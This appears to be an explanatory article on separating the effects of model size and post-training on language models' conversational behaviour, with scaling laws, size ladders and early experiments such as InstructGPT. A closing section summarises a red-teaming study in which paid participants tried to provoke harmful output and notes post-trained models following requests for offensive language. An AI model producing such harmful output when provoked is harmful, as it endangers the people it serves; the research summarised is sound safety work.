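# Model size and post-training as causes of differences in how language models converse

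## Model size, training recipe and conversational behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities again, until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on numbers inside the program called parameters, or weights, which are adjusted during training. Developers often publish several models under one name with different numbers of parameters, and these models can differ in manner as well as in skill. For example, one may qualify every answer while another agrees with whatever the user proposes. The number of parameters may cause such differences, and so may the training, especially the last stages, in which developers teach the model to answer people. Researchers have been trying to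 separate the two causes since at least 2022.

### From text predictor to conversation partner

Parameter count, or model size, is the number of trained weights in a model. Developers usually state it in billions, so "8B" in a model's name means eight billion. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, gives the usual range as 100 million to 500 billion.

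Training begins with pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to give the tokens that really came next a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering it. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why* that a base model asked for the capital of France may respond with a question about the capital of Germany, because quiz questions usually appear next to other quiz questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) had the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then went on to an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, replied to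 the same words with two sentences giving the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

Post-training, which covers all training after pretraining that shapes how the model responds, makes that difference. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good responses written by people or a stronger model, then adjust the weights to make those responses more probable. The weights are updated in the same way as in pretraining, but every example is now a request and an answer. After this stage, the model answers the question about France with "Paris" instead of continuing with a question about Germany.

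In preference optimisation, people compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training then makes replies of that kind more likely. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences, and then adjust the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs themselves and needs no reward model. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation. A blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking, while a warm one first calls the situation stressful and then suggests one quick practice run. The advice is nearly the same, but training on many comparisons in which people chose the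 warm reply moves a model towards replying that way.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program that checks the outcome, such as whether a sum is right. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training raises the probability of whatever led to the successful ones. For example, a model that used to answer 17 times 24 immediately and wrongly may learn to write out 340 and 68 before adding them, because attempts that show these steps reach 408 more often. Its replies become longer and more deliberate even though the program checks only the final number.

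Distillation trains one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, lists it among the standard methods and notes that the literature often treats it mainly as a way to compress a large model's performance into a small one. Distillation can also transfer conversational style. In reasoning distillation, developers fine-tune a model on the written-out reasoning of a stronger reasoning model. The resulting model may begin even its answer to a simple question about France with a few lines of deliberation, because its training text did.

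Developers combine these methods in different ways. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the Tülu 3 procedure as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and on instructions where a program can check whether the model complied. A model's recipe is everything about its training except the model's size: the data, the algorithms, their order and the output format they teach. The part after pretraining is the post-training recipe, and it produces an instruction-tuned model, which can follow instructions and hold a conversation. Post-training can take much less computation than pretraining. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Lambert puts the reinforcement learning at 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5 per cent of the 2.8 million hours spent pretraining the base model, though he adds that developers have raised the share a good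 deal since. Developers can therefore make many instruction-tuned models with quite different manners from one base model.

### Behaviour and ability

Conversational behaviour here means what a model tends to do in dialogue, such as whether it hedges, agrees with the user, tries to persuade, or discloses that it is an AI. It is distinct from task ability, which is what the model can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, make the same distinction between capabilities and propensities. In their terms, a model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried, and its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know enough to guide someone towards a biological weapon and still refuse to do so.

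Abilities and tendencies also differ in that more ability never makes a model worse at a task, while too much or too little of a tendency can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, and $500 with a probability of one in a hundred. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious chooser takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, so both have a lower expected payoff than the second option offers. Likewise, a model that qualifies everything is as unhelpful as one that qualifies nothing. A change in hedging between a small model and a large one therefore can't be called an improvement or a decline without specifying how much hedging the situation calls for.

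Some measures mix a model's skill with its tendencies. Whether a model changes a reader's mind depends on how well it argues and whether it tries. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system with strong communication skills but little inclination to manipulate, which will probably fail at persuasion tasks. Tests of factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer under social pressure, have a similar problem because a weak model has fewer correct answers to give up. Disclosing that one is an AI takes much less skill, so a test of it comes closer to measuring tendency alone.

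If ability grows with model size, a test that mixes ability with tendency will show an effect of size even where the tendency has not changed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise existing tests for confusing the two when the test situations vary in difficulty. In their own experiments, they wrote easy questions so that a wrong choice would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability.

Asking models about themselves can also mislead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answer to a described scenario is poor evidence of what it would do as an agent working with tools and a stream of real documents, though they concede that their evidence is preliminary. Still, a record of what a model did in a conversation is better evidence of how it converses than its prediction of what it would do.

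The word "behaviour" can be misleading in the older literature. Chang and Bergen use it for everything a model does with text, including grammar and arithmetic, so when researchers from that period wrote that behaviour improves with scale, they often meant that ability does.

### Why researchers expected size to matter

The expectation goes back to work on prediction error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured their loss, a number that is lower the more probability the model gives to the tokens that really come next. With enough data, the loss L fell along a smooth curve as the parameter count N grew:

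L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. By the same formula, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters would multiply it by about 0.85. The gains are modest but steady, and Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to perform better in all areas.

Parameter count is only one part of scale, though. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced *Chinchilla*, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat the 280-billion-parameter *Gopher* on a wide range of tests. It used the same amount of computation but did better because it was trained on four times as much text. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Developers now often train small models on far more text than that, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because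 a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. An 8B model and a 70B model from one developer may therefore differ in how thoroughly each was trained for its size, which is one of several flaws in comparisons across sizes.

Performance on specific tasks does not always improve smoothly as a model's loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, reversed direction or jumped suddenly. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, likewise report that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or decline. Many abilities do improve with model size, but the scaling curve for one task does not reliably predict the curve for another.

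Some researchers have come close to claiming that behaviour also grows with model size. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that coherent systems of values emerge in language models and scale with size. However, their data were stated preferences, and *Mind the Gap* points out that these often diverge from what models choose. Loss also seems to be a weaker guide to behaviour than to ability. Pretraining text includes both cautious and boastful writing, and a model with lower loss predicts both better, so lower loss does not by itself determine which style the model adopts by default when answering a user.

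### Stating the question

To compare the effects of model size and training recipe on a behaviour, we can vary one while holding the other fixed. B(s, r) is the measured rate of the behaviour, such as the share of replies that hedge, in a model of size s trained with recipe r. The size effect is B(s₂, r) − B(s₁, r), and the recipe effect is B(s, r₂) − B(s, r₁). The recipe effect is easiest to interpret when both models start from the same base model, because then only the post-training differs. If the size effect differs between the two recipes, size and recipe interact.

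Invented numbers show how the three can come apart. Suppose that four models hedge in the following shares of their replies:

| Size | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 20% | 50% |
| 70B | 24% | 35% |

No single figure describes the effect of size in this table, because the effect depends on the training recipe. The 70B model hedges 4 percentage points more than the 8B model under recipe A, but 15 points less under recipe B. A researcher who had only the A models would report that size hardly matters, while one who had only the B models would report that it matters a good deal and reduces hedging. The effect of the recipe also varies with size, since switching from A to B adds 30 points at 8B but 11 at 70B.

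Any comparison of the effects of model size and post-training also depends on how much each varies among the models being compared. Almost any difference in recipe will look large between an 8B and a 9B model, as will almost any difference in size between models with nearly identical recipes. A finding that post-training outweighs size therefore applies to particular sizes and recipes, and is of little use unless the reader knows which ones.

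### Why "model family" is a poor unit

Much published work compares models by family, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. These are series of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If the Qwen models in a study hedge more than the Llama models, the cause could be the architecture (the design of the network), the pretraining data, the sizes that the researchers happened to pick, or the post-training, and a comparison by family alone does not separate these causes.

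Even within a family, two models with the same name and size can differ considerably. The Allen Institute for AI released a small model called OLMoE Instruct in 2024, and later a second version with new post-training and mostly unchanged pretraining. Lambert reports that the average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48, though this is a change in ability rather than conversational behaviour. A model's family can also be ambiguous. Tülu 3 405B has a Llama base model but gets its manner from another institution's post-training, so a table sorted by family could list it under Llama or Tülu.

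The ingredients probably do not matter equally. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained small models of three quite different architectures on the same text in the same order. From the 80th training step on, the probabilities the models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or more across architectures. This is only a hint that architecture is the least likely source of a difference in conversational manner, because the study measured word prediction rather than conversation, in base models with 130 to 169 million parameters.

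Differences in pretraining data are harder to control for. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were pretrained on the same data. Llama and Qwen models were pretrained on different data, so researchers cannot assume that a Llama and a Qwen with equal loss are equally able. Measuring both models' loss on the same text does not solve the problem, because in the 2025 analysis by Lourie, Hu and Cho, the choice of text could reverse which of two pretraining corpora seemed better for a task.

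A family name can suggest candidates for comparing models by size. A developer's instruction-tuned models from one generation of a family come closer than most other public models to differing only in size.

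## How a size ladder works as a control, and which model families provide one

A size ladder is a set of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, which researchers can use to estimate how much a behaviour changes with size alone. Suppose that a 7B model hedges in 20 per cent of its replies and a 9B model from another developer hedges in 45 per cent. The models differ in both recipe and size, so size could account for part of the 25-point gap. Now suppose that the first developer has also released 3B and 14B models trained in the same way, which hedge in 19 and 22 per cent of their replies. Hedging rose by only 3 points while the parameter count more than quadrupled, so the step from 7B to 9B is very unlikely to account for 25 points, and the recipe is the more likely cause. Determining whether pretraining or post-training is responsible would require comparing different post-training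 on the same base model.

Researchers also use ladders to support a stronger claim, that post-training matters more than size. A researcher can rule out size as the explanation for one gap with just a ladder that covers it. Ranking the two causes is harder because the result can change with the range of sizes and the choice of recipes.

### What the inference assumes

The models in a size ladder have to be trained the same way, but models of different sizes can never match in every other respect. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) came about as close as anyone has in *Pythia*. They trained eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens each from the Pile, a public collection of English text. Every model received the same text in the same order, in batches of about 2 million tokens. Even so, the learning rate, which sets how far each training step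 moves the weights, falls from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.00012 for the largest. The shape of the network also changes unevenly with size. The 410M model has 24 layers, while the 1B model has 16.

When every model is trained on the same amount of text, the number of tokens per parameter varies with model size. Training on 300 billion tokens gives the 70M model about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the 12B model 25, so the small model is trained far more thoroughly for its size. Keeping the ratio at 25 for every model would mean stopping the 70M model after less than 2 billion tokens. These are different experiments, though both are reasonable and either could be described as using the "same recipe".

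Identical settings may also suit some model sizes better than others. Biderman and colleagues used batches four to eight times the usual size for their models below 1B parameters, and a network design that other researchers advise against below 6B. To their surprise, the small models did as well as comparable models from elsewhere. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) applied one fixed recipe to training sets of different sizes, but found that longer training and stronger safeguards against memorisation worked better in most cases. They varied the amount of data rather than the number of parameters, but a fixed recipe could presumably suit one model size badly for similar reasons.

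A flat ladder is informative only if the measurement could have detected a change. If two models each hedge in about 30 per cent of 200 replies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them extends about 9 points either way. A finding of no significant size effect is then compatible with a true effect of 8 points. With 10,000 replies from each model, the interval shrinks to about 1.3 points either way.

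More data won't reveal an effect of size if every model scores near the maximum. In *Thinking While Speaking* (2025, revised 2026), Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues built a voice agent called ConvFill, in which a small model talks to the user while a larger, slower one works out the answer. They fine-tuned seven small models, from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, for the talking role. In simple everyday conversations, a grading model judged 99 or 100 per cent of turns helpful for all seven. On difficult factual questions, the share rose from 90 per cent for the smallest model to 98 per cent for the largest.

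The direction of the effect can even depend on the choice of test. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five Chinese models, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens. They measured how much each model's word probabilities helped to predict how long people look at words as they read. For readers of a detective novel, the improvement in fit for total reading time grew from 1,216 with the smallest model to 2,642 with the largest, but for readers of encyclopaedia-style passages it fell from 100 to 28. Reading times are very different from conversational manner. Still, even with this unusually clean ladder, a researcher who had used only one of the texts would have drawn a confident conclusion about the direction that was wrong for the others.

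### Which released families qualify

Few suites of models are trained on identical data, which Zhu and colleagues call a major obstacle to studying the effects of size. They cite a study of Dutch whose models differed in both size and training data, so nobody could separate their effects.

*Pythia* is the strictest ladder in wide use. Its training text and the order of that text are public, so a researcher can change one thing and rerun the training. Biderman and colleagues did this by changing most masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the last 7 or 21 per cent of the training text, which reduced gender bias on a targeted test. The drawback for research on conversation is that all the Pythia models are base models, so the researcher has to do the post-training.

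The Allen Institute publishes post-trained OLMo models, along with its data and intermediate versions. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026), which tested many OLMo models, lists instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models at 7B, 13B and 32B. The larger models were pretrained on more text. The 7B model had about 4 trillion tokens, while *Olmo 3* (2025) reports 6.5 trillion for the first pretraining stage of the 32B model.

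The institute has released Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, at 7B and 32B, with checkpoints of both after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. A researcher can therefore measure the effect of size at each stage and the effect of each stage at both sizes. The Instruct models are harder to compare because the 7B model belongs to Olmo 3 and the 32B model to Olmo 3.1, a later release, so a difference between them could come from the revision. Comparing OLMo 2 32B with Olmo 3 32B holds parameter count constant but doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the first stage of pretraining used 6.5 trillion tokens for the older model and 5.5 trillion for the newer one.

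Tülu 3 is probably the most useful ladder for this question because it comes in 8B, 70B and 405B sizes and uses the same base models as Meta's own instruction-tuned versions. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists one supervised fine-tuning dataset and one reward model for all three sizes. The same procedure, however, produced a different set of preference data for each size. This must be partly because the procedure compares the model's own replies with those of other models, and an 8B model and a 70B model write different replies. For the strictest comparison, researchers can use the versions released after supervised fine-tuning, before training on the preference data.

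With the commercial families, the first thing to check is whether the developer made the small models from the large ones, commonly by pruning or by distillation during pretraining. In pruning, the developer removes parts of a trained network and then trains what is left to recover the lost performance. In distillation, the small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next token. Either method can make the small model resemble the large one for reasons unrelated to size, and the ladder then understates the effect of size. If the developer distilled only the smaller models, the training method also changes partway up the ladder, and any effect of that change on behaviour will look like an effect of size.

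Meta pruned its Llama 3.2 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B and used the outputs of the 8B and 70B models as training targets, so the 3.2 models differ from the 8B model in training as well as size. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of hedging, nevertheless gives Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B as its example of one recipe at two sizes. The Llama 3.1 family allows a cleaner size comparison, but Meta used its 405B model to improve the post-training of the 8B and 70B models.

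Alibaba gave its largest Qwen3 models a four-stage post-training procedure and trained the models of 14B and below mainly by distillation from them. A comparison of Qwen3 8B with Qwen3 32B therefore reflects differences in both size and training method. The five models from 0.6B to 14B form a better ladder, although all of them were trained to imitate the same teachers. Google trained the 27B version of Gemma 2 in the ordinary way and distilled the 9B and 2B versions from a larger model. Gemma 3 is more consistent because Google used distillation at every size.

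| Family | Sizes | Constant across sizes | Changes with size | Smaller models made from larger ones? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | Text, order of text, token count, batch size | Learning rate, network shape | No |
| OLMo 2 | 7B, 13B, 32B | Sequence of post-training stages | Amount of pretraining text | No |
| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Sequence of stages for Think | Release version of Instruct | No |
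| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Fine-tuning data, reward model | Preference data | No, but the Llama 3.1 base models are Meta's |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B, 70B, 405B | General procedure | Help from the 405B model in post-training | Partly |
| Llama 3.2 (text models) | 1B, 3B | Pruning and distillation | Share of the 8B model removed | Yes, both |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | General procedure | Not published in detail | None reported |
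| Qwen3 (dense models) | 0.6B to 32B | General pretraining procedure | Post-training method, between 14B and 32B | Yes, 14B and below |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | General post-training procedure | Pretraining method; text (2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens) | Yes, 2B and 9B |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | Distillation at every size | Amount of pretraining text | Yes, from a larger teacher |

Meta, Alibaba and Google do not publish their training data, so for their model families the third column repeats the developer's description. Outsiders can't check these descriptions as they can for Pythia, OLMo or the post-training of Tülu 3.

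### The range of sizes

Suppose that a behaviour rises by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The size effect between models with s₁ and s₂ parameters is then

size effect = 10 × log₁₀(s₂ / s₁)

From 3B to 8B parameters, the ratio is 2.67 and its logarithm is 0.43, so the size effect is about 4 points. From 1B to 100B, it is 20 points. A recipe effect of 15 points falls between these, so one researcher could report that the recipe outweighs size and another the reverse, even though they agree about how the models behave. The size and recipe effects are equal when the larger model has about 32 times as many parameters as the smaller. The size effect would be 6.6 points across the OLMo 2 rungs in the table, which span a factor of 4.6, and 17 points across the Tülu 3 ladder, which spans a factor of 51. Size would therefore outweigh the recipe only on the Tülu 3 ladder.

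The formula assumes steady growth, but some effects appear only above a certain size. Biderman and colleagues tested whether their models were more accurate on questions whose key terms were common in the training text. This correlation appeared about 45 per cent of the way through training in the models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, and was largely absent in the smaller ones. A ladder that stopped at 1.4 billion parameters would have shown almost no sign of it.

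Scores that Lambert and colleagues published for comparison with other models show what range can do in practice. They averaged six safety tests, with higher scores meaning safer responses:

| Instruction-tuned model | 7B or 8B | 70B or 72B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 85.5 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 | |

Between 8B and 70B, recipe clearly matters more than size. The Tülu score rises by 2.8 points and the Llama score by 1.3, while the gap between them, on the same base models, is 10.3 points at 8B and 11.8 at 70B. At 405B the gap disappears because Meta's model scores 10.3 points higher than its 70B version. Lambert and colleagues reported the 405B results separately and changed the prompts for some of the other tests, so the last column is slightly less comparable. Even without that column, a flat ladder under one recipe is weak evidence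 that another recipe would produce a flat one, because the Qwen score rose by 12 points over nearly the same size range in which the Llama score hardly moved.

Recipes can also differ by a little or a lot, and there is no natural unit for measuring the difference. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to a reference model's, Tülu 3 405B scored 30.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 49.8 after DPO and 51.4 after reinforcement learning. Comparing the first two versions gives a recipe effect of 19.4 points, while comparing the last two gives 1.6. The size effect from 8B to 70B on the same test is 15.3 points, which is smaller than the first recipe effect but larger than the second.

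### Comparing the largest differences

Studies often summarise each cause by the largest difference it produced, which favours whichever cause the researchers tested more often. Four post-training recipes can be paired in six ways, but two sizes can be paired in only one. Repeating each comparison with several topics or conversation partners increases the absolute difference between the number of recipe comparisons and size comparisons.

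To see how strong the bias is, suppose neither cause has any systematic effect and every measured difference is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The largest absolute difference then has a median of 5.3 points across two size contrasts and 10.6 points across twenty recipe contrasts. The recipe would look twice as powerful as size only because there were ten times as many recipe contrasts to pick the largest from.

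Zhang and colleagues rank size, recipe, family and runtime settings by their largest differences, so their ranking is open to this objection. They checked this with a permutation test, which shuffles the labels on the contrasts and counts how often chance produces as large a ratio between the maxima. After 10,000 shuffles, they reported a probability of 0.005 for the ratio of recipe to family. However, that result is for repair, meaning replies that correct an error or misunderstanding, and they treat their repair measure as exploratory. They report no such result for hedging, their main measure, or for the ratio of recipe to size.

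Comparing the average absolute difference for each cause is safer than comparing the maximum, because the average doesn't grow just because a study includes more contrasts, though measurement noise still inflates it when samples are small. Researchers can also choose one contrast per cause before collecting the data, or repeatedly draw as many recipe contrasts as there are size contrasts and compare each draw's maximum with the largest size difference.

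### Trends that change when families are pooled

Combining model families to get a longer size ladder can make the effect of size look reversed. Suppose that one developer's 1B and 3B models hedge in 40 and 44 per cent of replies, and another's 8B and 30B models hedge in 10 and 14 per cent. Hedging rises with size in both families, but a line fitted through all four points slopes steeply downwards because the larger models come from the developer whose models hedge less.

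The ConvFill experiment provides a real example of trends within model families that pooling hides. A small model fills the silence while a larger model is still working, and it may say something wrong, such as telling the user that a restaurant has a table just before the larger model reports that it is full. Srinivas and colleagues measured non-contradiction, the share of these filler phrases that did not conflict with the information that followed.

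On the difficult factual questions, the trend across all seven models was not statistically significant, but the score moved in opposite directions within two families. It rose with size in SmolLM2, from 89.5 per cent at 135M to 94.4 at 360M and 95.8 at 1.7B, and fell in Gemma 3, from 97.2 per cent at 270M to 92.2 at 1B. On MultiWOZ, a set of longer conversations about tasks such as booking, the pooled score fell with size. The SmolLM2 score also fell, from 85.9 to 82.8 per cent, while the Gemma score barely changed.

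Srinivas and colleagues take the opposite trends as a sign that architecture, training methods and data affect this measure more than size does. That seems plausible, since all seven models learned the talking task from the same dataset and differed mainly in what came before it. But the Gemma trend comes from only two models, and Google distilled both.

A regression can correct the error in the hedging example by giving each family its own baseline, so that it compares models only within a family. This would not be enough for ConvFill, because a single slope for all families would average the SmolLM2 increase with the Gemma decrease and again show little effect of size. Each family needs its own slope, which requires at least two sizes per family, and Srinivas and colleagues had only one Qwen model and one Llama model.

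## Early experiments that crossed size with post-training, 2022 to 2023

To separate the effect of size from the effect of post-training, researchers need a crossed design, in which models of at least two sizes each receive the same two or more kinds of training. Four early experiments used this design, one from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google. These companies had base models of several sizes and could give each the same post-training. The companies kept the weights private, so outsiders could not repeat the experiments on the same models.

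### InstructGPT: what raters preferred and what the models could do

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from OpenAI's GPT-3 base models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, most of which came from OpenAI's customers, and ranked models' responses. The researchers used the written responses for supervised fine-tuning and the rankings for RLHF, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. In the final version they also mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, because without it the models lost some of their skill on standard tests.

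This is a fairly strict comparison of model sizes. Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6B reward model for all three sizes, partly to make the sizes easier to compare. However, they chose the learning rate separately for each size, and computing costs limited them to trying two rates for the largest model in the reinforcement learning stage.

The contractors preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B base model, GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Contractors who had not produced training data had similar preferences. Many of the test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results changed little with prompts that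 customers had written for GPT-3.

One of the published samples suggests why raters could prefer such a small model. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, the 175B base model produced three more story assignments, while InstructGPT at the same size wrote the story. A person who wants a story will usually choose a mediocre one over a fluent list of assignments. The base model may well have been able to write the better story, but the raters were judging its actual response.

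Scores on standard tests of ability look quite different. The table gives results with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | 1.3B base | 1.3B InstructGPT | 175B base | 175B InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| Questions that need counting or comparing (DROP) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
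| French to English translation | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

Post-training changed these scores by at most 3.7 points in either direction, while the larger model scored at least 8.5 points higher in every comparison. The small InstructGPT model was therefore much less capable than the large base model. Raters preferred the small model on a particular mix of prompts, of which about 57 per cent asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming and only about 18 per cent asked for classification or answers to questions.

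A month later, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reported a similar split on a task with a right answer, which was to remove offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. GPT-3 succeeded 1.1 per cent of the time at about 1.3B and 38.5 per cent at 175B, while InstructGPT succeeded 2.5 and 35.6 per cent of the time at those sizes. The gap between the two models at 175B was slightly smaller than the margin of error, and nearly all of the difference in success rates came from size.

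Ouyang and colleagues also published truthfulness scores, which contain a large interaction. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, such as whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. The table shows the percentage of answers that separate judging models, trained for the purpose, classed as both true and informative:

| Training | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.3 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
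| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no pretraining text | 52.4 | 57.4 | 75.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text (InstructGPT) | 28.5 | 46.4 | 68.9 |

From 1.3B to 175B parameters, the score rises by 5.8 points for the base model, 0.4 after supervised fine-tuning and 40.4 for InstructGPT. InstructGPT's lead over the base model therefore grows with size, from 9.2 points at 1.3B to 43.8 at 175B. Mixing in pretraining text also matters much more for the smallest model than for the largest.

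However, the pattern depends on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the models trained without pretraining text became less informative with size, and their score fell from 78.9 to 58.8. The larger models presumably followed the instruction more strictly. Truthfulness also requires knowledge, so this test measures a model's ability as well as its tendency to be truthful.

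Neither size nor post-training had much effect on toxic language when the models continued ordinary text. The average toxicity score was between 0.227 and 0.234 for base and InstructGPT models of every size. Chang and Bergen reach a similar conclusion about size from the wider literature on base models. But when the models were prompted to produce biased and offensive language, the score at 6B was 0.26 for the base model and 0.51 for InstructGPT. At 1.3B the two scores were almost the same. Post-training had made the larger models better at following instructions, including instructions to produce offensive language.

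Raters' preferences also depended on the kind of post-training. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175B base model separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared each result with the 175B model that had only had supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' responses. InstructGPT won 73 per cent of its comparisons with that model, while the FLAN version won 30 per cent and the T0 version 27. These gaps of more than 40 points come from differences in post-training, since all three were post-trained versions of the same 175B base model.

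The researchers also noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the 175B model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors that might affect it. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came partly from their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility about what is known. They didn't measure how often the model did this, so it is only an early suggestion that a line in a rating guide can change a model's manner.

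The headline comparison, between a small post-trained model and a large base model, is less relevant now because people mostly converse with post-trained models. It is weak evidence about which of two post-trained models they would prefer. On AlpacaEval 2, where even the weaker Tülu 3 models could already answer requests, DPO raised the score only about 4 points more than increasing model size from 8B to 70B did.

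### Red teaming: size mattered under one kind of training

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developer can find weaknesses. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 such attempts from 324 paid participants in the United States. They tested Anthropic models with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, each in four versions:

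- a plain language model, with one sample conversation in its prompt so that it would reply as an assistant;
- a prompted model, with 14 sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless replies;
- a rejection sampling model, which generated 16 replies and kept the two that a reward model rated least harmful;
- an RLHF model, trained to produce replies that the same kind of reward model scored highly.

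The researchers randomly assigned participants to models without telling them which one they had. After each conversation, participants rated their success from 0 to 4. The reward model scored every reply for harmlessness, and the researchers used the lowest score in each conversation as their main automatic measure.

By that measure, larger RLHF models were harder to provoke, while the other three versions showed no clear trend with size. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to provoke overall, though Ganguli and colleagues thought they often stayed harmless by being evasive. At 52B, the RLHF model was about as hard to provoke as the rejection sampling model. The longer prompt made little difference at any size, which surprised the researchers because it had reduced toxicity in their earlier tests with fixed prompts.

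This is a clear early example of an interaction between size and post-training. Rejection sampling and RLHF also gave different results, even though both started from the prompted model and used a reward model to favour harmless replies. Small models may have learned less from that reward than selecting among 16 replies could achieve, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

The evidence for the interaction has two weak points. First, it does not appear in the participants' own ratings, which showed no clear trend with size for any version. Those ratings are noisy, though, since reviewers who reread 1,000 of the conversations agreed only poorly to fairly about which attempts had succeeded. Second, the automatic measure uses the kind of score that RLHF had trained the models to raise, so a larger model might be better at earning a high score without people judging it to be equally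 better.

Second, Ganguli and colleagues trained each model with a reward model of the same size, so a better reward model may account for some of the improvement at larger sizes. OpenAI had avoided this by using one reward model for every size. Differences between participants are a less likely explanation. Although about 15 per cent of them made 80 per cent of the attempts, the main results held when the researchers adjusted for individual skill and for how harmful each participant's aim was.

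Later tests have not shown that the RLHF result holds generally. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the share of unsafe responses from Gemma 3 models was 6.2 per cent at 1B, 8.6 at 4B, 15.6 at 12B and 14.5 at 27B. All four models had been post-trained, yet the two larger models were less safe than the two smaller ones. The tests differ from Anthropic's, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but together they show that safety can still rise or fall with size after post-training.

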